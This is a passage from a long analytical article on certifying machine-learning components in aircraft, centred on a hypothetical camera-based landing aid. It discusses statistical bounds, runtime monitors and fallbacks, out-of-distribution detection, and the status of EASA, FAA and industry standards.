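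Assuming that values follow a bell curve does not remove the need for many samples either. On that curve, a value with a one-in-a-billion chance lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a million samples will seldom reach five, so the estimate depends on the curve's shape where there are no data. In one comparison on ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates came within 1 percent of the exact probabilities in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that RoMA works for ordinary probabilities, but the comparison did not test it at one in a billion. Levy and Perl admit that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system could be certified as a result.

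Levy and Perl also split the total risk among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. These weights are the exposure figures that makers find hard to estimate. The certificate excludes novel conditions, and Levy and Perl state that it becomes invalid once the environment differs materially from the one tested.

### Which guarantees survive a departure

Departures affect the guarantees in different ways, depending on what each assumes about the input.

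| Guarantee | Assumption about the input | Familiar conditions in new proportions | A novel condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | It lies in the described region | Holds | Holds only if the input is still in the region |
| Safety Net | It matches an entry in the table | Holds | Holds for the listed quantities, but may miss what matters |
| Bound from held-out data | It is an independent draw from the tested distribution | Weakens | Lapses |
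| Conformal prediction | It is exchangeable with the recorded data | Weakens | Lapses |

A proof holds regardless of how often each input occurs. If fog became ten times as common, every property that α,β-CROWN has proved about ACAS Xu would still be true. A statistical guarantee would weaken, but if no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the error rate can rise at most k-fold. Ten times as much fog could therefore raise a bound of 3 in a million to 30 in a million, or lower the conformal range's coverage from 99 percent to 90. If a condition could not have occurred in the test, k is infinite and there is no bound.

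A proof can also be true but useless. The Safety Net depends on every other aircraft broadcasting its position. If an aircraft reports the wrong altitude, the system gives advice that is right for the reported altitude, not the actual one. If an aircraft broadcasts nothing, the system gives no advice about it. For image components, the proofs cover only tiny neighbourhoods of known pictures, and practically every picture the camera takes in service will fall outside them.

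Bensalem and colleagues conclude that absolute guarantees are infeasible in an open environment and that engineers should aim for statistical ones. This is sensible for a landing aid in ordinary conditions, but most of the aid's risk lies in departures from those conditions, where a statistical guarantee is weakest. Collision avoidance is easier to safeguard than a system that relies on camera images, which have no simple check, because a few lines of conventional code can check whether an altitude or a speed is inside the range that the proof covers and switch to a fallback if it is not.

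## Can a system detect a departure and fall back safely?

A certifier would not need to know how the landing aid behaves in every condition if the parts around it could reliably stop its mistakes from causing harm. Engineers' preferred solution is to enclose the learned component in a conventional monitor and fallback, then ask the certifier to approve both by established methods. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a slide presentation, allows the learned component to behave unexpectedly as long as the architecture around it keeps that behaviour from affecting safety.

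The approach works well when the monitor can measure the danger directly, such as an airplane's height above a mountain. It works much less well when the monitor has to assess a camera image, which can be nearly as hard as the landing aid's own task.

### Two controllers and a switch

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea of falling back to a safe controller to the simplex architecture, which Seto and others proposed in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. A sophisticated controller normally runs the machine, and a switch gives control to a simpler one when the machine gets too close to a limit. Engineers can verify the simpler controller thoroughly. It may perform worse, but it only has to keep the machine safe.

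ASTM, a standards organisation, published a version for aircraft in 2017 under the number F3269. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is mainly for drones, though it may also suit some functions of crewed aircraft. It surrounds the unproven function, which can be a neural network, with four conventional parts:

- An input manager checks that incoming data are in range and consistent with one another.
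- A safety monitor continuously compares the behaviour of the function, or of the whole aircraft, with set limits.
- One or more recovery functions produce a safe alternative output.
- A switch passes on exactly one output at a time, as the monitor directs.

The designer sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner limit that triggers the switch. Suppose a drone must stay inside a corridor and can drift towards the edge at 10 metres a second. If the monitor and switch need half a second and the recovery turn takes another three seconds, the trigger has to be at least 35 metres inside the edge. A trigger further in is safer but interrupts more flights that were in no danger, so ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate.

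The four conventional parts need the same assurance level as the function they protect, which means level A if that function's failure could be catastrophic. The maker can then update the network after approval with little new certification work. This would remove a serious obstacle for learned components, since every retraining otherwise undermines the earlier test evidence. However, ASTM warns designers not to use the architecture as a substitute for good design of the function itself.

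A system on US Air Force F-16s shows the method at its best. It tracks the aircraft's state and the terrain, and when a crash into the ground is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, steers clear and hands control back. It does not have to determine why the pilot was flying at the ground. Nothing comparable protects an airplane whose landing aid places the runway fifty metres to the left of its true position. The airplane could fly a smooth, stable approach towards the grass without exceeding any limit on speed or bank angle.

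ASTM accounts for this through a rule on coverage:

coverage = (conditions where a monitor works) ∩ (conditions where a recovery function works)

The designer must determine both sets in advance and ensure that the system operates only where they overlap. This is fairly easy for the drone's corridor, because satellite navigation supplies the position. For the landing aid, the designer would have to show in which conditions the monitor detects a misread runway, and nobody can do that for a novel condition. A certifier who applied the rule strictly would therefore limit the aid to conditions that people had already identified and the airplane could detect.

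### What a monitor can check

Monitors check different things, and each kind misses something. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates checks on operating limits, the input and the network itself. The table divides the last group in two.

| What the monitor checks | Example for the landing aid | What it can overlook |
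|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Distance from the runway, bank angle, visibility | Conditions that no sensor measures |
| Familiarity of the input | An unusually bright or featureless image | A familiar-looking image that the network misreads |
| The network's uncertainty | Low confidence, or disagreement between several networks | Confident mistakes and shared ones |
| Plausibility of the output | A runway that jumps sideways between images | A steady, plausible mistake |

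Checks on operating limits are the easiest to certify, because they are usually simple rules. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines five grades of fog for an automated valet-parking system, the worst being visibility under 60 metres, and similar bands for rain, light and speed. The paper's system combines the current readings with evidence about the network and its data to estimate how far to trust the obstacle detector at that moment. But the car still has to measure the fog, and the National Academies committee points out that if a learned vision component does this, its errors also become the monitor's errors.

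*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European regulator EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls the second kind of check "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data, because statistical guarantees hold only for inputs from the tested distribution. Unfamiliarity is still only a rough guide to failure, since a network can process an unfamiliar image correctly and make an error on a familiar one.

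### Three monitors on a runway detector

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a task very similar to the landing aid's. They trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all from within a defined range of approach positions and angles. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images from outside that range. They counted an image as a mistake if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there.

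The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approved range. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The third recorded the network's internal values during correct runway detections in training, then rejected detections whose values fell outside the recorded ranges. The last column of the table was calculated from the published figures.

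| Monitor | Mistakes caught (share of all images) | Mistakes missed (share of all images) | Correct answers rejected (share of all images) | Mistakes among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Limits and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
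| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors caught nearly half the mistakes, but they rejected 41 percent of all images to do it. They caught mistakes on 9.7 percent of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught mistakes on about 8.2 percent. Mistakes remained on 17.7 percent of the images that passed all three monitors, hardly better than the 20.2 percent without any monitor. Used alone, only the check on internal values was clearly better than chance.

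This somewhat understates how well the first monitor works, because it is supposed to reject images from outside the approved range even when the network reads them correctly. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework, and a real landing aid could compare successive images. Even so, they conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

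They then degraded the test images with five effects, such as fog and blur, at three strengths each. In the heaviest fog, the monitor for unfamiliar images caught nearly all the mistakes, but only by rejecting 95 percent of the images. They consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare, and that seems reasonable for thick fog.

Under a medium-strength blur resembling frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6 percent of images, and the same monitor caught only about a sixth of those mistakes, probably because the blur barely changed the four properties it measures. The check on internal values, the best of the three on ordinary images, caught only about 6 percent of the mistakes under the heaviest noise. A certifier therefore can't assume that a monitor's detection rate, or even its ranking, will hold when the kind of departure changes.

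### Missed departures and false alarms

A much better monitor would still raise mostly false alarms, because departures are rare. Take the earlier invented figures, in which 1 approach in 1,000 is a departure and the monitor detects 95 percent of departures. Suppose that it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary approaches. In a million approaches, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
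|---|---|---|
| Departure | 950 | 50 |
| Ordinary approach | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Although the monitor is right on 99 percent of approaches, about 91 percent of its alarms are false. Each false alarm means an unnecessary go-around, so the airline has good reason to ask for a less sensitive monitor. Uber's engineers faced the same pressure when they made their test car wait a second before emergency braking.

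The certifier would want a more sensitive monitor, but greater sensitivity brings more false alarms. How many more depends on how well the monitor separates ordinary approaches from departures. Suppose it gives every approach a score and raises an alarm above a threshold. If the scores of ordinary approaches follow a bell curve, and those of departures follow the same curve shifted upwards, the figures above imply a shift of about four standard deviations. Lowering the threshold to meet the earlier limit of about 9 missed departures in 10,000 would raise the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 20 percent. Missing only 1 in 10,000 would mean false alarms on about 40 percent of ordinary approaches. No airline would accept either rate, so the maker needs a monitor that separates the two groups better.

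The maker would then have to show that the improved monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 departures. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 representative departures without a miss. At 1 departure per 1,000 approaches, collecting that many in real operation would take 30 million approaches, the same number the maker would need to test the landing aid directly against a limit of 1 in ten million.

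A monitor therefore reduces the testing only if the maker can stage departures instead of waiting for them. Makers can stage fog, glare and dirt on the lens, and a simulator can supply thousands of examples. The staged departures would still have to match the natural mix, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

A detector trained only on familiar inputs cannot always learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error as its training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable if every combination is allowed. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If a hazy image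 could equally well come from an ordinary approach or from one through smoke, no detector can tell which it was.

Detection can be impossible even without overlap. Suppose the maker's recordings include no approaches with visibility between 3.0 and 3.1 kilometres. Such approaches might be departures, or they might be ordinary approaches that the recordings missed by chance. The recordings would be identical in both cases, so a detector trained on them would treat those approaches the same way and be wrong in one case. More recordings make the gaps smaller but never close them all.

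For fully connected neural networks, a basic design, Fang and colleagues proved that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help in practice. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives similar impossibility results for a measure of how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. This measure does not depend on a threshold, so choosing a better alarm threshold does not solve the problem.

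These results rule out a detector that works everywhere, but not detectors that work under stated conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is at least a known distance from all familiar ones. The detector accepts an input only if it is closer than that distance to a recorded example, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples are recorded. Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the probabilities in one of the two groups vary smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have properties like these.

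The distance condition probably holds for a camera image that shows only smoke, but it is much less likely to hold for an image of a half-repainted runway, which differs from one of an ordinary runway in only a small area. Engineers can measure distance between the network's internal representations instead of between pixels, but if training never required the network to distinguish old paint from new, it may represent the two runways almost identically.

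The maker also cannot find out beforehand whether such a condition holds for future departures. The National Academies committee states in Finding 3-7 that detectors of novelty, and of conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), are valid only if the training data vary in every important way that later departures will vary, an assumption that "cannot be checked prior to deployment". The maker could not tell from the data, for instance, that the state of the runway markings had never varied.

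The committee suggests a way to estimate a novelty detector's error rate. Engineers train the detector on more and more known novelties, measure each time how well it detects others they held back, and extrapolate the trend. This is worth doing because a detector that fails on held-back novelties will surely fail on some future ones. But good results support claims only about novelties that resemble the known ones, so a 95 percent detection rate in this test should not be used in the risk formula as the rate for all departures.

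### When the monitor and the component fail together

Multiplying the component's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate assumes that the two fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 on a million further tests.

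Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. Yet several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1 percent of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, eight would fail together only about once in five billion tests. Knight and Leveson had suspected that programs would fail together, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make the same mistakes on them.

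The same can happen to a learned component and a learned monitor. Suppose that 10 percent of images are hard, and that each of the two fails on 10 percent of the hard images and never on the rest. Each then fails on 1 percent of all images, so multiplying the rates predicts a joint failure on 1 image in 10,000. If the two fail independently within the hard images, the true figure is 1 in 1,000, because both fail only on those images. The overlap may be greater if the monitor uses the same camera and training data as the component.

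Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for a special case. Channel A does the complicated work and certainly contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect. As Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, state the result,

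P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is settled before the system is used, so it does not vary between inputs, although an imperfect B's failures might cluster on the inputs that are hard for A. The bound allows for this by assuming that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If A fails on 1 use in 1,000 and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given use is at most 1 in 100,000.

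*Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* specifies that the result applies only if the system has at least one guaranteed safe state. In the basic case, each channel must be able to bring the system to that state on its own. A certifier also has to estimate both probabilities, and doubts about them may be connected. For example, a mistake in the shared requirements would make A less reliable and B less likely to be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues stress in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that the product is valid only when B is simple enough for perfection to be plausible.

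A few lines of code that compare height with a fixed minimum could meet that standard, but a detector of unfamiliar images could not, because its makers already know that it misses some. The detector's probability of imperfection is therefore 1, so the bound is no lower than the landing aid's own failure rate. The detector may still prevent many accidents, but its makers would have to demonstrate that by measuring how often it and the landing aid fail together, and such rare events are hard to test for.

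### Where the system can go

Detecting a departure helps only if there is a safe way to respond. Knight and Leveson report that two programs controlled the railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red, because a stopped train is safe in most circumstances. The Airbus A310 also compares two programs that control its slats and flaps. It disconnects the system if the programs differ too much, because the crew can continue the flight and land using backup procedures.

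A car can usually stop, and it can slow down before it is clear that anything is wrong. But stopping in a fast lane or on a level crossing creates a new danger, and the Waymo cars that waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco blocked other drivers. An aircraft on approach can climb away. Pilots practise this, and it keeps the aircraft clear of the ground while they decide what to do. But fuel runs down, and the fog may still be there on the next approach. The alarm also has to come early enough for the aircraft to climb before it hits anything.

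Whether a fallback is safe may depend on who is nearby. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of an unmanned cargo aircraft whose monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, to keep it away from populated areas. Ending the flight may be acceptable for an aircraft carrying parcels over empty fields, but an airliner has no equivalent fallback. Its flight controls must keep working until it lands, and a ventilator must keep working until somebody connects the patient to another one.

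When no safe state exists, the fallback has to do the essential part of the job. This is possible for a learned flight controller, because engineers know how to build a conventional one that flies less efficiently. But nobody has a conventional program that finds runways in camera images reliably enough to take over from the landing aid. The landing aid's only fallbacks are to abandon the approach or use other equipment, such as a radio landing system if the airport has one.

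### Handing over to a person

Many systems rely on a person as the last fallback. ASTM allows a human to serve as a recovery function, and in one of its examples, a learning autopilot, the pilot is the second backup, after a conventional one. In the F-16 example, the pilot is instead the unproven function, because a pilot may occasionally be disoriented or incapacitated. According to the standard, a licence does not fully cover the ways people fail.

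The pilot's reliability at the moment of handover matters more here than the pilot's reliability in general. Fog that blocks the camera's view also hides the runway from the pilot, so the two may fail together. A go-around is a good fallback partly because the pilot can rely on instruments. By contrast, a driver who takes over from a car in blinding glare still has to see the road through that glare.

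People also get little practice at the cases that matter most. Suppose a pilot flies 200 approaches a year with the hypothetical monitor. It raises about two false alarms a year and a true one about every five years, so most of the alarms the pilot gets are false. About once in 100 years of flying, it misses a departure and the pilot gets no warning.

A warning may be of little use if it leaves the driver too little time to act. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second. If its driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over, the car travels 150 metres before the driver begins to brake. The monitor must detect the problem from further away than that. In the Tesla crashes in glare and dust, the alert came only at the last moment, if at all.

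## What do aviation authorities require?

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished writing rules for components like the landing aid. The European regulator, EASA, has published guidance in several issues since 2021, made it a condition of individual certification projects, and proposed its first general rules in November 2025. The guidance and the proposed rules build on learning assurance, which is process assurance adapted to learned components. Conventional process assurance concentrates on showing that the code meets its requirements, but learning assurance moves much of that effort to the data and the training, because engineers can learn almost nothing about how a network will behave from the code that runs it.

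Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA as saying that the main challenge was to guarantee that a component trained on samples would perform adequately on "unseen operational data". Such data includes both new pictures of an ordinary runway in ordinary weather and pictures of a half-repainted runway. Test results on ordinary pictures are good evidence of how the component will perform on the first kind, but may be no guide to the second. EASA's objectives are much better suited to the first kind.

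### The steps of learning assurance

The process came out of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. Engineers usually draw aviation development as a V, with requirements running down one side and verification up the other. The project added a second V for the data and the training, so the diagram became a W. Combining the account by Cima and colleagues with EASA's later guidance, the maker of the landing aid would do roughly the following:

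1. Describe the conditions in which pilots will use the whole landing system. EASA calls these the operational domain.
2. Derive the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. This is more detailed, and might include the brightness of the image and the apparent width of the runway.
3. Write requirements for the data, such as the sources of the images and the accuracy of the labels. Then collect the images and divide them into three sets, for training, for comparing candidate networks and for the final test.
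4. Choose the network designs to try and the measures of success before training starts.
5. Train and compare networks until one remains.
6. Evaluate that network on the final test set, and give its failure cases to the engineers who carry out the safety assessment.
7. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and verify it again there.
8. Check independently that the data meet their requirements and that the team used them correctly.
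9. After approval, monitor the aid in service for declining performance and for inputs that no longer resemble the test data.

Converting a trained network to run in an airplane can change what it detects. The maker might train the network with 32-bit numbers and run it in the airplane with 8-bit ones, and it may then miss a runway edge that it only just detected before. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after conversion.

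They also warn that testing several networks on the final set can invalidate the statistics. Suppose the maker tests 50 networks on the same million images and submits the best. Its score is partly luck, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality should be 0.19 percentage points instead of 0.12. The increase is small, but a certifier who is told only about the submitted network won't know to apply it.

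Mistakes in the second step are harder to catch. According to Werner and colleagues, the component's ODD also has to guide how the maker selects, collects and prepares the data. If the maker leaves the state of the runway markings out of the ODD, the data requirements will probably omit it too. Then nobody will deliberately vary the markings in the test set, the independent check won't reveal the gap, and the monitor won't check the markings. The maker could carry out every later step perfectly without discovering the omission.

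### The objectives that bear on departures

In 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, a 283-page guide to machine learning applications. The table summarises the objectives that matter most for departures from ideal conditions and shows whether each requires a number, an argument or a record of work done.

| What the maker must do | Form of the answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
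| Define the operational domain and the component's ODD | A record, with ranges and distributions | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Show that the data are complete and representative | An argument | Whether the ODD itself is complete |
| Give a bound on generalisation | A number | Performance on a different distribution |
| Verify stability and robustness, including in adverse conditions | A record of tests and analysis | Behaviour in conditions that nobody thought of |
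| Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD | A working function and a record of its tests | How many novel departures it misses |
| Watch performance in service | Numbers, compared with thresholds set in advance | Anything before the first approval |
| Decide whether the remaining risk needs further protection | An argument | How large that risk is |

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a component can be on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the bounds from learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues report that Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft, divides the objective in two. The maker gives one bound before testing the network (a priori) and another from the test results (a posteriori).

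Dividing the objective is an improvement because a bound from test results can be tight enough to use. But both bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the improvement applies only to ordinary conditions, and the certifier still has no bound for a half-repainted runway.

The robustness objectives address the problem more directly. Christensen and colleagues explain that the maker must show stable and robust behaviour across the entire ODD, including edge cases and corner cases. EASA defines an edge case as one that is rare on one parameter of the ODD, such as a very low sun, and a corner case as one that is rare on at least two, such as a low sun in fog. Both definitions depend on the parameters listed in the ODD, so an approach to a half-repainted runway in clear daylight is neither if the ODD has no parameter for paint.

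EASA sets no general pass mark for these tests, so the maker has to set one in its own requirements. In September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions that aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific might ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. A maker could truthfully answer yes after testing the aid on a few hundred foggy images, so the certifier would also have to ask how often the aid failed on them and how much fog the airplane will meet.

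For monitoring, EASA wants the system to check that its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution, and to inform the user. A single image can be out of range, for example because it is too dark, but checking the distribution requires data from many approaches. If the maker expected fog on 1.6 percent of approaches and the aid met it on 10 out of 100, all on different days, the operational profile has almost certainly changed. A monitor that checks each image separately would not detect this change. EASA does not specify what share of departures from the ODD a monitor has to catch, and simple monitors have performed poorly on runway images.

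The maker must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or the system needs another layer of protection. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes EASA's aim as bounded and managed uncertainty, since nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. EASA regards the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for the traceability that learned components lack. They are a weak substitute, because an engineer who traces an output to a line of code learns why the program produced it, while finding that an input was inside the ODD shows only that the maker had declared such inputs acceptable.

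The objectives also largely let makers choose their own methods. Two makers could therefore offer evidence of very different quality for the same objective, and the certifier would have to judge both without an agreed standard.

### How far the European rules have got

EASA sorts systems by how they share work with people. A Level 1 system assists someone who makes every decision, a Level 2 system may act automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with limited or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 system can still be dangerous if the pilot cannot notice its mistakes.

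| Document | Scope | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and more types of AI | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses pending in September |
| Second rule proposal | Requirements for individual areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
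| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for some learned components, up to assurance level C | Draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026 |

The concept papers have no legal force of their own, and EASA writes that Issue 02 is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can make them binding for a particular project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a design feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that it had already done this in certification projects.

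EASA wrote its three-page special condition on machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after an applicant proposed to include a deep neural network in a system. The condition cites the certification specifications for small airplanes. Its central requirement is that the applicant demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in Issue 01 of the Concept Paper. EASA said the condition was needed because the existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. It did not mention rare conditions as a gap, although its list of the challenges of machine learning includes guaranteeing robustness and managing residual risk.

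The UK Civil Aviation Authority has consulted on the same text. Adopting it would give British applicants clear objectives with very little new drafting. But Issue 01 dates from December 2021 and covers only Level 1, and EASA has since replaced it. British certifiers would also face the same difficulty in deciding how much evidence is enough.

### The first general proposal and the AI Act

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) calls it the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI and says its subjects include AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers data-driven systems that assist people or work in a team with them, so its scope would include a landing aid that advises a pilot but not an airplane that lands itself without supervision. According to Halldale's *Navigating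 the Runway*, EASA also plans to limit the criticality of the systems at first and to exclude those that keep learning in service.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet issued the second proposal or responded to comments on the first. The first proposal may therefore change before anyone has to comply with it.

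The proposal is also EASA's response to the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. EASA describes the new specifications as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules must take these requirements into account. The maker of a landing aid would therefore deal with them mainly through EASA's certification process.

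For rare conditions, the Act adds little to what aviation already requires. It calls for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but gives no failure rate and no method for estimating how often a system will encounter conditions outside its design. It has more influence on human oversight, which it requires to be effective. Proposed Issue 03 includes ideas for meeting that requirement in Level 3 systems. One is an independent system that imitates a watchful person when nobody is present. Such a system would be a runtime monitor, and would work best where it could measure the danger directly.

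EASA (2026) said that Proposed Issue 03 also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stored knowledge. The guidance is therefore expanding faster than methods for meeting it are being developed.

### The joint industry standard

Makers will probably rely more on the industry standard for machine learning than on the regulation, as they do with DO-178C for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on it since 2019. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324.

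SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft covers only components that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. The highest assurance level it covers is C, the level for failures whose worst effects are major. A maker cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment requires a stricter level. The committee presents the level C limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

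The committee has had trouble finishing the standard. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August, when publication was planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft and gives 7 December 2026 as the group's next meeting and 31 December as the target publication date. The documents with supporting information and example applications are due in June 2027, so even if the standard meets its December target, its first users will have to interpret it without them.

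The draft's approach treats an installed network as software that is either correct or incorrect. The presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. Both can hold only if the requirement includes a tolerance. A network that misses 2 percent of runways can then be correct, and the engineers who design the rest of the system must make those misses harmless. This is a fair description of how a learned component works, but the 2 percent applies to a particular mix of conditions, and the engineers also need to know what happens when that mix changes.

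The limit at level C also takes no account of how strong the evidence for a component is. A Safety Net for collision avoidance reproduces the right answer for every entry in a table, which is far stronger evidence than anyone can offer for a camera-based landing aid. But wrong collision-avoidance advice can be catastrophic, and the first edition would exclude the Safety Net if the hazard assessment therefore gave it level A. The landing aid would still qualify if its worst failure were only major.

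The limit applies to the learned component, not necessarily to the whole system. Aviation practice sometimes allows one part to have a lower assurance level when an independent part provides enough protection. Cima and colleagues examine how to assign these levels to a network and the components around it. A learned component at level C could therefore contribute to a more critical function. The maker would have to show that the protection was independent, which would be hard if the monitor used the same camera as the learned component.

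### The American approach

The FAA began formal work on learned components in about 2022, later than EASA, and started with individual applications. When a company seeks approval for a specific product, the FAA can record the unresolved questions in an issue paper, which documents how that project might comply with the rules. The FAA kept this approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. It aims to establish what evidence particular uses require, and later to turn that experience into broader standards.

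The roadmap distinguishes *learned* systems, which stay fixed after training, from *learning* systems, which continue to change in service. This matters for testing because if a component changed every week, its test results would keep going out of date.

Starting from applications helps with rare conditions because the FAA can ask the maker of a landing aid about half-repainted runways and the maker of an engine monitor about worn sensors, whereas EASA has to write objectives that suit both. But issue papers are usually not public, so if the FAA and one maker agree on a good way to estimate how often a landing aid will encounter glare, the next maker may not hear of it. The joint standard could combine the two approaches if both authorities accept it.

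### Daedalean's landing aid

The closest real counterpart to the landing aid is a Daedalean system that uses a camera and a neural network to guide landings. Daedalean and EASA studied it in their first joint project, from July 2019 to March 2020, and produced the W-shaped process and a way to include a neural network in a conventional safety assessment. Their 135-page report was unusually detailed for its time, and a 104-page public extract appeared in March 2020.

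The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, dealt with a camera system that detects other aircraft. Cima and colleagues give three reasons for choosing it: its potential safety benefit, its similarity in complexity to future products, and its possible use in more autonomous aircraft. The team covered the steps left over from the first project, including conversion to aircraft hardware, and examined how to detect inputs outside the expected distribution. By the end, it had investigated every step of the W.

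Neither project was a certification, and the report on the second states that it should not create expectations about any future approval. Daedalean formed partnerships with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne to sell the first avionics based on machine learning. EASA used the landing system as a worked example in its Concept Paper, and AIN's *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* (2024) describes it as a Level 1A application. A Level 1A system improves what the pilot can perceive and leaves every decision to the pilot.

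The joint reports record no approval of either system at any assurance level. EASA's September 2026 overview of its work on AI lists papers, proposals and research, but no certified product. Seven years after the first project began, the public result is a method that others can follow.

Researchers have applied the method to simpler cases. Christensen and colleagues report that others have shown that learned components are compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, including classifying runway signs. These demonstrations were on paper or in a laboratory, and some, such as the sign detector from Dmitriev's team, used little real data.

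### Process assurance and the two unknown quantities

Supporters of learning assurance can point out that aviation never measured the failure rate of its ordinary software either. It relied on a strict process and built a very good safety record. Learning assurance applies similar discipline to data and training, and the first standard would limit machine learning to functions where mistakes do limited harm. If those functions perform well for some years, authorities can allow it in functions where mistakes do more harm.

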